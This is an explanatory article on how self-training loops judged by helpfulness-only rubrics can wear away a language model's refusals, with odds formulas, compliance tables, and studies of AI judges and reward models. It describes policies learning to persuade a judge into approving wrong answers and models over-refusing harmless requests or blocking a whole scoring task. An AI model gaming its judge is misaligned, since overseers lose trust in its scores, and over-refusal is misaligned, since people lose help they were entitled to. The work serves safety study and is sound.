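# What happens to refusals and caution when self-training rubrics reward only helpfulness

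## What is a self-training loop, and what does a helpfulness-only rubric reward?

A self-training loop improves a language model using answers the model wrote itself. In each round, the model writes several answers to each of many requests, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The judge is also a language model, sometimes the same one being trained, and it scores answers using a rubric, a set of written criteria for what earns points. People write the rubric and supply some starting data, and after that the loop can run with little human labour.

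The wording therefore matters, because a quality that no criterion mentions earns no direct reward. A helpfulness-only rubric has criteria for how well an answer serves the request and none for harm, so caution is one such quality. Caution here includes refusals, which are responses that decline to do what the user asked, such as help with a fraud. It also includes hedging, warning, asking clarifying questions, sending people to a doctor or a lawyer, and admitting to not knowing something. One cannot tell from the rubric alone whether caution survives training under it.

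### From raw text to a trained assistant

A language model first learns to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With only this initial training, the model completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues with stray dates and scraps of web text. Several more steps turn such a model into an assistant.

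The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

In the next stage, the InstructGPT team trained the model on human feedback. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and outputs a score. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained (the policy) generates answers and is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely.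 A penalty kept the policy close to the reference model, the earlier version produced by supervised fine-tuning.

Learning from AI feedback replaces the contractors with a language model. According to Lambert, the feedback model in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, receives a request, a list of written principles and two answers, and picks the answer that is better and closer to the principles.

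Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can train directly on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, without reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this comparison makes the penalty for drifting from the reference model part of the method.

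Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains on how each answer's score compares with the scores of other answers to the same request. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with introducing GRPO, which saves computing power by omitting the extra "critic" model that older methods need. The policy writes a group of answers to one request, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the policy more likely to write the first two answers and less likely to write the last two. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal. *RePO* (2025) proposes reusing earlier samples to reduce this problem.

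The scores increasingly come from a judge with a rubric. Lambert dates the growth of this practice to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted something close to a checkable answer for tasks that have none. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K, where each s is the score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Any harm that no criterion covers has a weight of zero in this sum.

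Many rubrics leave out harm because the task gives little reason to consider it. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten criteria cover matters such as the number of artefacts, their different cultures, clarity and a sense of intrigue, and one about danger seems unnecessary. But a prompt for generating science rubrics, in the same chapter, lists "safety checks" among the things that can count as essential.

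### One round of Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known early loop with a judge of this kind came from Meta and New York University. In learning from human feedback, the reward model usually stays frozen at the quality the human data gave it. To get past this limit, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model judge its own answers and intended its judging to improve along with its answering.

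The first model in the series was Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with no chat training, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written examples from the public Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of judging answers. Each judging example included a short justification and a score, and only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had were kept.

1. Somebody or something has to supply new requests. In the design, the model writes them itself by imitating the seed examples. In the main experiments a different and fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the whole pool in advance to save time. The team checked on 30 cases that the models in training could have done this job too.
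2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request, with enough randomness that they differed.
3. The same model read each answer alongside the judging prompt, justified a verdict in up to 100 words and gave a score from 0 to 5. Because the scores varied from one reading to the next, it did this three times and the team took the average.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a pair, chosen against rejected. Where the two scores were equal, the team threw the pair away.
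5. DPO on these pairs produced the next model.

The first pass yielded 3,964 pairs, and the second yielded 6,942, with the improved model as both writer and judge. Yuan and colleagues counted three iterations, but the first was supervised fine-tuning, so the loop itself ran twice.

The model improved on the paper's chosen measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. It also became a better judge, with its agreement with human raters rising from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. Its answers more than doubled in average length, which the paper says might account for part of the gain.

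The paper includes no safety evaluation. Its description of the goal mentions answers that are "helpful (and harmless)", but the scoring criteria don't include harmlessness, and the limitations section lists safety as a topic for future study. Because judging improved from round to round, the paper raises the possibility that safety could improve too, with later models catching difficult cases that earlier ones missed, if the judge evaluated specifically for safety. That condition matters because a judge can get better at scoring relevance and clarity without getting better at recognizing danger.

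Later work largely kept this set-up. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same five-point rubric word for word and ran the standard loop for four rounds as a baseline. Its tests covered chat quality, science questions, mathematics, factual questions and code, and again none measured refusals. The paper found that the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over the rounds, so later rounds had less and less to train on.

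In these loops, the rubric's text stays fixed while the model applying it changes. Shan and Shao group self-rewarding models with newer methods in which the criteria themselves change, and they warn that updating the policy and the rubric together risks feedback loops and drift in what the criteria mean.

### The five-point rubric

The judging prompt asks for points that add up, one for each of five criteria. In paraphrase:

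1. The answer is relevant and gives some information connected with the question, even if it is incomplete.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question, though without fully resolving it.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It reads as the work of an AI assistant, addresses the question directly and comprehensively, and is well organised and helpful.
5. It fits the question impeccably, contains nothing extraneous, and shows expert knowledge in an engaging and insightful form.

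Yuan and colleagues summarized these criteria as relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. None covers what somebody could do with the answer, who might get hurt, or whether the answer is true. The closest the rubric comes to a test of accuracy is a mention of expert knowledge and a reminder to use web search, which the model couldn't do. No criterion clearly awards a point for an honest "I don't know."

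The team had first tried another five-grade rubric, from earlier work on generating training data, whose lowest grade included answers that are "controversial". That is a weak safety criterion, but a judge could have used it to mark down some unsafe answers. The team dropped that rubric because of its low agreement with human rankings, not for safety reasons. The model's scores under it matched those rankings on only 26.6% of pairs, against 65.1% with the additive version.

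Suppose a user asks for a text message that poses as a bank and gets customers to type in their passwords. One answer declines, explains that the message would serve a fraud, and offers to describe how people can recognise such messages. It earns the rubric's first point if the judge interprets "some information" generously. It misses the second and third points because it does not address the question. It is well organised and sounds like an AI assistant, but the fourth point also requires a direct and comprehensive answer, so it misses that point and the fifth. Its total is at most 1, and a bare "I can't help with that" gets 0.

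The other answer is a fluent, convincing message with a note on when to send it. It is relevant, covers the question, is useful and clear, and shows expertise, so it gets 5, or 4 if the wording is clumsy. In the pairing step, the fraudulent message becomes the chosen answer and the refusal the rejected one.

If all four sampled answers are refusals, no pair can favour compliance over refusal, but training can still favour one refusal over another. If one refusal scores 1, 1 and 0 over three readings and another scores 1 each time, their averages are 0.67 and 1. Because these are not tied, the pair is kept, and training favours the more forthcoming refusal over the curter one. Much therefore depends on how often the model complies to begin with, and small shifts in that rate can add up over repeated rounds.

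This scoring applies the rubric exactly as written, but a real judge may depart from it, especially if earlier training led it to rate refusals favorably.

### Three situations that look alike

A training run can ignore harm in three ways, and a result from one may be weak evidence about the others.

When a silent rubric is used with a training set that has no harmful prompts, training never compares a refusal of a dangerous request with an answer to it. If the model's refusals of such requests change anyway, the change must be a side effect of something else that training altered. The experiments of Yuan and colleagues are probably close to this case, since a chat model wrote the prompts in imitation of general-purpose questions, though the paper doesn't report how many were harmful. Even without harmful prompts, a helpfulness-only rubric penalizes some refusals. For example, it rightly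 gives a low score to a model that won't explain how to kill a Python process, which is an over-refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request.

If the prompts also include harmful requests and the rubric stays the same, refusals compete with harmful compliance, as in the bank example. Harmful compliance here means a substantive answer to a request the model should have refused. The rubric still doesn't say to penalize refusals. A refusal scores badly only because it lacks the content that earns points, and the judge has some room to score it differently.

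A rubric that explicitly penalizes refusals leaves the judge no room to favor them. It deducts points for declining, or sets the score to zero, whatever the request was. If the judge follows the rubric literally, the penalty can make no difference compared with a rubric that doesn't mention refusals, because best-against-worst training uses only the order of the scores and a refusal comes last either way. The penalty matters when the judge tends to favor refusals, because without it that preference can affect the scores.

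### Two meanings of "helpful"

So far "helpful" has meant doing what the user asked. It can also mean serving the user's interests, and the two meanings can easily favor different answers. Suppose a user asks for a week of menus at 600 calories a day. On the narrow reading, the best answer is the menus. On the wide reading, the best answer warns about the risks of eating so little or asks about the person's health first. Under the fifth criterion in the rubric above, a judge could count the warning as extraneous on the narrow reading or as expert knowledge on the wide one. The choice of reading determines how much caution a helpfulness-only rubric rewards, and often nobody has made that choice deliberately.

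Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to follow a user's intentions, including both explicit instructions and implicit wishes such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. This is closer to the wide reading. They recognized that these aims conflict when a user requests something potentially harmful, and in training they prioritized helpfulness to the user. In the final evaluations they asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead, "since this is what we really care about". They acknowledged the mismatch and left the design decisions needed to remove it to future work. They had also asked contractors whether outputs were potentially harmful, but stopped because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

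The wide reading protects the user, but neither reading protects the bank's customers, whose interests are opposed to the user's, because the rubric rewards only service to the user. Caution on behalf of third parties requires a criterion about harm, or a judge that applies one without being asked.

### How researchers measure refusals

Tests of refusal come in two kinds, one with harmful requests and one with harmless requests that look harmful.

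The first kind includes StrongREJECT, which has 313 forbidden prompts (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*). It scores a refusal as 0 and any other answer from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing it is. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories and classifies each response as fulfilment or refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 harmful behaviours and uses automatic classifiers to measure the share of attempts in which a model carries them out.

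*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. It sorts responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with 80,000 safe prompts that models may wrongly reject, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. In a typical borderline case, a shop owner asks about common shoplifting methods.

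Studies of a self-training loop need to test both safe and toxic prompts, because a fall in refusals is good only if the refused prompts were safe. Models that reject more toxic prompts also tend to reject more safe ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two across 32 models.

StrongREJECT, which *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) still included among the evaluators it compared, mixes willingness with ability in its scores. A loop that makes answers more detailed could therefore raise the score while the model refuses exactly as often as before. Used as a training reward, the same formula would penalize refusals. SORRY-Bench avoids mixing willingness with ability but misses milder forms of caution. Xie and colleagues count an answer as fulfilment whenever it gives substantial help with the unsafe instruction, even if it opens with an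 ethical disclaimer, so a model that stopped adding disclaimers would get the same result.

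## Why would a rubric that never mentions safety change how often a model refuses?

A model either refuses a request or answers it, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A refusal scores low on a helpfulness-only rubric, so if the judge applies the rubric as written, training makes the model refuse less and answer more. The size of the change depends on the difference between the two scores and on whatever limits changes to the policy.

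### The odds formula

Training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training maximises the average reward minus this penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the best possible policy under this objective. It takes the probability that the reference model gives each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), where r is the reward for that response, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaling affects every response to a request equally, so it cancels out when one compares two kinds of response. If every answer earns the same reward and every refusal earns the same lower one, then:

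new odds of answering = old odds × exp((reward for answering − reward for refusing) / β)

When scores vary among answers and among refusals, the multiplier becomes the average of exp(r/β) over answers divided by its average over refusals. The highest-scoring responses have the most weight in each average.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that the reward gap equals β. One round multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, which raises compliance to 2.7%. The effect of the next round depends on which model it uses as its reference.

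| Rounds completed | Compliance if the last model is the reference | Compliance if the original model stays the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 36% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 60% | 2.7% |

Each round multiplies the odds of compliance by e again if the reference moves, but a fixed reference gives every round the same best policy, which further training cannot improve on. If the judge preferred refusals by the same margin, one round would instead cut compliance to about 0.4%, so these results depend on what judges prefer, which the next section covers.

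This idealised calculation assumes that each round finds the exact optimum and that the gap never changes. The gap in the example is also small by the standards of DPO, where a reward difference represents the log odds that the judge prefers one response. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 means that the judge prefers the answer in 52.5% of comparisons. If the judge preferred it 75% of the time, the gap would be eleven times β, and the best policy would comply almost always after a single round. Real runs stop far short of that optimum because the training steps and preference pairs are limited. The table illustrates how the effect compounds and is not a forecast.

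### Which model is the reference?

Iterative DPO typically uses each round's policy as the next round's reference, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which warns that any bias the policy has picked up then passes into the next objective. Yuan and colleagues start each model from the previous one, which suggests that their reference also changes between rounds but doesn't confirm it.

Developers have a reason to update the reference model each round, because doing so can improve performance. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. It solved 83.9% of a set of school mathematics problems with an updated reference and 79.9% with the original one, up from 77.5% before the rounds began. They explain that updating the reference in effect optimises the reward with no penalty.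 They suspect this helped because a program can check a mathematical answer, whereas rewards for general chat are less accurate. They also cite earlier work in which chat models improved from round to round with the original model kept as the reference. Keeping the original reference is therefore a workable and safer choice for refusals, though it may reduce performance.

Reinforcement learning setups vary in the same way. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically resets the reference to a recent snapshot of the policy, because otherwise the penalty for moving away from the reference comes to dominate and updates shrink. Other developers have dropped the penalty, so the formula no longer limits how far the policy can move.

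*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) proves a compact version of the compounding result: the best policy after i rounds with a moving reference is the best policy for one round with penalty β/i. Five rounds in the table therefore amount to one round with a fifth of the penalty. But results about optimal policies don't always predict what training produces. In the paper's experiments on a summarisation task, no weaker fixed penalty did as well as resetting the reference, though in theory one should have.

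Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested the compounding more directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, using personality traits. They gave a small Qwen model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated rounds of DPO, preferring the latest model's responses to the original model's. Each round used its starting model as the reference. When each round continued from the last model, the trait often grew, in some runs until it could hardly grow further. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow, and in the one configuration where it did, the growth stopped after the second round. The two columns of the table show a similar pattern. But the experiment had no judge and built in a preference for newer responses, so it cannot show how large the gap would be for refusals.

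### Why erosion can start slowly

The formula assumes that training includes both refusals and non-refusals. In a real run, the model learns only from the responses it samples, so one that refuses 99% of the time has few non-refusals to learn from.

*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all the responses in a GRPO group get the same score, only the KL penalty, if the run uses one, still acts on the policy. If a model answers a harmful request 1% of the time, the chance that a group of eight responses contains at least one answer is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The other 92% of groups consist entirely of refusals and, if the judge scores those refusals equally, contribute nothing to the reward signal. With four responses per request, as in the loop of Yuan and colleagues, the chance is 3.9%. With thirty it is 26%, so a developer who samples more to find rare good answers also finds more of the rare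 harmful ones. On harmless mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues found a usable pair for 60% of problems with six attempts and for 92.5% with thirty.

As the model complies more often, more groups provide a training signal. At a compliance rate of 2.7%, about 19% of groups of eight responses contain at least one answer, and at 17%, about 77% do. A developer who checks refusals only after the first round could easily see almost no change and conclude that the rubric is harmless. Ordinary training charts may not reveal the problem either, because *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that loss and accuracy can look stable while groups supply no gradient.

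When the model does answer instead of refusing, GRPO reinforces the answer strongly. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the seven refusals all get the same lower score, the answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each refusal gets about −0.4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so these advantages are the same whether the judge scored the answer four points higher or half a point higher.

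Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates how this division changes the odds of success when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, each round sets the odds of success to the reference model's odds times exp(1/(β√(p(1−p)))), where p is the success rate in the previous round. At p = 1% the square root is about 0.1, so the division enlarges the reward gap tenfold. Mroueh did not study harmful compliance, so applying the formula to it is an inference. If harmful compliance counts as success and β = 1, the best policy goes from 1% compliance to over 99% in one round, even with the original model as the reference. The 2.7% ceiling in the table therefore applies only to rewards that are not rescaled this way.

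Mroueh's calculation assumes exact optimisation and exact knowledge of p, which a group of eight responses cannot provide. In a real run, compliance would plausibly stay flat at first and then rise rapidly, but the timing would depend on how the 1% is spread across requests. If the model complies 1% of the time with every harmful request, the figures above apply. If it always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest, no group contains both compliance and refusal, so the rewards never compare the two directly.

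### Training with no harmful prompts

If the training set has no harmful requests, training neither rewards nor discourages refusing them. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also applies only to the training prompts. It keeps the policy close to the reference on cooking questions and cover letters, but does not directly preserve its behaviour when someone asks how to make a weapon.

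Two side effects of training, generalisation and forgetting, could still change those refusals. Generalisation carries a habit learned on harmless requests over to harmful ones. For example, a model that learns to stop refusing questions about killing a computer process may become readier to answer other questions with "kill" in them. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured how a manner of answering spread beyond the training set. They trained a small Google model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels, rewarding the quality of the argument. On everyday advice posts, which the training did not include, the share of indirect responses fell from 25.5% to 6.2% by the model's own scoring. The drop was smaller, 10.6 percentage points, when scored by a larger judge that stayed fixed. Indirectness is not refusal, but the result makes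 it credible that other kinds of caution could shift without any relevant training examples.

Forgetting does not require such a resemblance. Training changes weights that many behaviours share, so a behaviour that isn't practised can weaken. The results of Yuan and colleagues show traces of this. Between their first and third models, the score on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, fell from 35.5 to 31.9, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed level. They attribute such drops to training prompts that had little to do with the skills tested. Refusing dangerous requests would also go unpractised and might weaken too, though this is an inference.

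Most prompts that a model writes in imitation of ordinary questions are probably harmless. A chat model with safety training is unlikely to write requests for help with fraud, and Yuan and colleagues also filtered their prompts by similarity, keywords and length. None of this is a measurement. Suppose, though, that one prompt in a thousand were harmful, so that a pool of 4,000 contained four. If the model gave four responses to each and complied 1% of the time, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one of those prompts received both an answer and a refusal. The rubric's preference for answering would therefore have little opportunity to affect training.

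That protection is incidental, and it disappears if a developer uses prompts from real users, some of whom ask for harmful things. It might also weaken if the model being trained writes the prompts and produces harmful ones more often as it learns to refuse less.

### When the policy is also the judge

The calculation so far assumes that the reward gap stays constant. In a self-rewarding loop, however, training the policy also changes the judge. A model that has become more willing to answer harmful requests might also score refusals lower, which would widen the gap and strengthen the next round's push toward compliance. If the gap grew by 0.25β each round, from β in the first to 2β in the fifth, the model in the table would reach 95% compliance after five rounds instead of 60%.

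Self-training can also make refusals more common. A model that refuses firmly may rate refusals highly, whatever the rubric's wording, and each round would then strengthen both tendencies. If so, a small difference in the judge's initial leaning could decide whether refusals become more or less common. Both accounts are inferences from the set-up.

Training changes a judge that shares the policy's weights. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had their model compare its own arguments in pairs, in both orders, with the judge updating at every training step. Afterwards they tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. On pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with people about 82% of the time at both points. But the share of pairs it left undecided, mostly because its verdict changed when the order was swapped, rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. They scored undecided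 pairs as ties during training, so this change would weaken the training signal and slow any drift.

Using a separate judge does not necessarily stop training from exploiting the judge's errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used one Gemma model as both policy and judge on school mathematics, and the judge's approval became inflated in three of five otherwise identical DPO runs. When a model from the Qwen family judged the responses from two of the inflated runs, it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers, up from 35%. This suggests that the responses had become more persuasive in general and that the shared weights were not the only cause. The Qwen judge accepted at most 1% of the same wrong answers when it had to solve the problem itself first, but refusals have no answer key that a judge could work out this way. The difference between runs is also a reason to distrust results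 from any single run.

### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in repeated self-rewarding, dependence on the initial model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. One might conclude that the initial model's refusals disappear too.

The theorem covers a narrower case, in which the reward is the log of the probability that the model itself gives to a response, with no rubric or judging prompt, and each round uses the current model as its reference. Fu and colleagues measure how unsure the starting model is with a "policy condition number", κ₀, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. If that probability is one half on every prompt, κ₀ is 2, and if it is 1%, κ₀ is 100.

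They first show that a single round can fail when κ₀ is large compared with the number of training samples, n. Failure here means that the new model gives its own likeliest response a probability of one half or less. They then bound the chance of low confidence after T rounds by an expression proportional to

(1/√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where c is the lowest confidence that the model has in its likeliest response on any prompt in any round. Only the second term in the brackets contains κ₀, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. What fades is therefore the harm done by initial unsureness. The bound concerns how confident the final model is in its own favourite response, and that response can be a refusal inherited intact from the first model.

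Under this reward, established refusals should grow stronger. With a penalty of weight 1, the best policy squares the odds between any two responses, so a stock refusal that is 99 times likelier than a particular harmful answer becomes 9,801 times likelier. This is an inference from the objective that Fu and colleagues state, since they do not discuss refusals. The result transfers poorly to a loop with a helpfulness-only rubric, where the reward depends on the content of the response and can favour an answer that the model seldom gives. The theorem also does not settle the separate information-theoretic argument that a closed loop must lose safety, which is part of the case for enforcing safety outside the loop.

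In the odds formula with a moving reference, each round adds gap/β to the log odds of complying, and the initial model determines only the starting log odds. A model that refuses more often at the start therefore takes more rounds to reach the point where it usually complies. If the gap equals β, a model that starts at 1% compliance passes 50% in the fifth round, and one that starts at 0.1% passes it in the seventh.

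## Does an AI judge favour refusals when its rubric says nothing about them?

Refusals reliably score low only if the judge applies a helpfulness-only rubric as written. Most judges are chat models trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests, and the evidence suggests that this training affects their scoring, though unevenly. Safety-trained judges are more lenient than human users towards refusals on ethical grounds, and some probably prefer a refusal to a compliant answer when the request is plainly dangerous. In general chat, refusals still lose more comparisons than they win.

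### Judges and users on the same refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two models and pick the better response or declare a tie. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had two AI judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, decide 49,938 of these comparisons again. The judges used a standard prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), with instructions to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt doesn't mention harm, so the study in effect tests a helpfulness-only rubric.

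Pasch used a classifier to separate ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as no access to current news.

| Evaluator | Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | Technical refusals: won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% / 51% / 41% | 16% / 46% / 39% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 59% / 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% / 15% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

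The win rates alone exaggerate the difference between the judges and users, because users declare many more ties, some of which are probably between two refusals. The ratio of wins to losses is a better guide. For ethical refusals, it is 0.16 with users, 0.46 with Llama and 0.62 with GPT-4o. If the judges were only breaking ties that users had left, technical refusals should have gained about as much, but their ratio rises only from 0.35 with users to 0.37 with Llama and 0.45 with GPT-4o.

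A regression that controls for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of opposing response shows the same pattern. An ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowers it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o. The leniency is therefore specific to ethical refusals, which is consistent with it coming from safety training, though Pasch did not test the cause. The judges treated answers that carry an ethical warning much as users did.

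The logarithm of each judge's win-to-loss ratio for ethical refusals gives a rough estimate of the gap in the odds formula. The gap in favour of the other response is about 1.9 with users as judges, 0.8 with Llama and 0.5 with GPT-4o. With a moving reference, a loop judged by GPT-4o would need about four rounds to push as far towards compliance as one round judged by users. The shift could still be large in a single round. With β at 0.1, as Yuan and colleagues set it, GPT-4o's gap would take the best possible policy from 1% compliance to about 55%.

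The estimate mixes harmful requests with harmless ones. In an earlier paper on the same data, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), Pasch found that users judged refusals less harshly when the request was highly sensitive, for example because it involved illegal content. The later paper doesn't break down the AI judges' verdicts by sensitivity, so it can't show how they judge refusals of plainly harmful requests. Some of the refusals they favoured may have been refusals of harmless requests.

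### Reward models trained only on helpfulness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied scoring models that started with no safety training. They trained 54 reward models from GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models, using sizes up to 1.7 billion parameters. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained three versions of each of six base models, one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both, and repeated this with three random seeds.

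They measured how often each reward model scored the correct response highest on 17 helpfulness tasks and 8 harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, *RM-Bench* (2024), includes harmless questions from XSTest, where the correct response answers and the wrong one refuses. The table gives average accuracies on some of the two-response tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

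| Task and correct response | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests: refuse | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests: refuse | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Harmless XSTest requests: answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs: the stronger answer | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| LLMBar, four adversarial sets: the answer that follows the instruction | 21–41% | 64–74% | 21–43% |

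Models trained for helpfulness almost never preferred refusing a dangerous request, while models trained for harmlessness almost never preferred answering a harmless one. Neither learned to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. OpenAI had a related problem when a helpfulness-only reward model failed to distinguish good refusals from disallowed answers.

More surprisingly, the harmlessness-trained models did much better on LLMBar's adversarial pairs (last row), where the wrong answer reads well but misses what the user asked for. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against answers that only look helpful. If so, a helpfulness-only reward would lose some quality as well as safety.

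Another possible explanation for the harmlessness-trained models' success on LLMBar is that they mark down whatever looks helpful. This would make them fail on the easy AlpacaEval pairs, which set an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and they did prefer Alpaca's answer 82% of the time. An experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. When Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the neurons most active on harmlessness data, the models' accuracy rose by 18 points on the easy AlpacaEval pairs and fell by 7 to 12 points on the adversarial LLMBar sets. The harmlessness-trained models also led on factuality (33%) and on following precise instructions (26%), but these were four-way choices, where guessing would get 25%.

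These reward models are small, and the experiment did not use them to train a policy. They also lacked the safety training that a large chat model has already had when it judges with a helpfulness-only rubric. Together with the Chatbot Arena results, these findings suggest that when a judge shows caution that its rubric doesn't ask for, the caution comes from its earlier training, since preferences about helpfulness did not produce any here.

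### How widely judges differ

If earlier training shapes how judges treat refusals, judges with different training should treat them differently, and they do. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* and used it to test more than 80 models. The benchmark's safety section has 490 prompts that call for a refusal and 250 harmless requests from XSTest, for a total of 740.

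ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, scored the refusal higher for 93% of the dangerous requests and the answer higher for 87% of the harmless ones. Lambert and colleagues also tested Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, using the reward implied by its DPO training. It too scored the refusal higher for 93% of the dangerous requests, but it scored the answer higher for only 42% of the harmless ones. UltraRM-13B scored the refusal higher for just 18% of the dangerous requests and the answer higher for 95% of the harmless ones. A developer could therefore switch training from rewarding refusals of dangerous requests to rewarding answers by swapping one public reward model for another.

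Chat models prompted to act as judges also varied, with safety scores from 55.6% for Cohere's Command R+ to 89.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o scored 86.7% and Llama 3 70B 69.2%, the same order as in Pasch's comparison. Even if GPT-4o judged every harmless request correctly, it would have had to prefer the refusal for roughly 80% of the harmful ones to score that high. If the judging prompt left out safety, as the standard one does, using GPT-4o as the judge would push a policy towards refusing clear-cut harmful requests. This is compatible with Pasch's results, because many Chatbot Arena requests are not clear-cut.

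AI judges seem to differ more in how they value refusals than in whether they recognise them. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three AI judges from different companies labelled translations and summaries. They agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, with a kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.75 to 0.80 for added disclaimers, and the judges agreed only roughly on quality.

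An AI judge can also decline to score a response. *Dual Standards* (2026), a study of chatbot moderation, tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third judge, but the model blocked every request on safety grounds, according to a summary by Lantern, a developer of anti-censorship software. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the same task. In a training loop, blocked judgements would leave harmful prompts without scores, so the outcome would depend on how the developer's code handled missing values.

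More recent judges from the Gemini 2.5 and Claude families reach safety accuracies of 88% to 91% on RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), and the best reward models reach up to 97%. The range is narrow partly because these are the benchmark's top performers.

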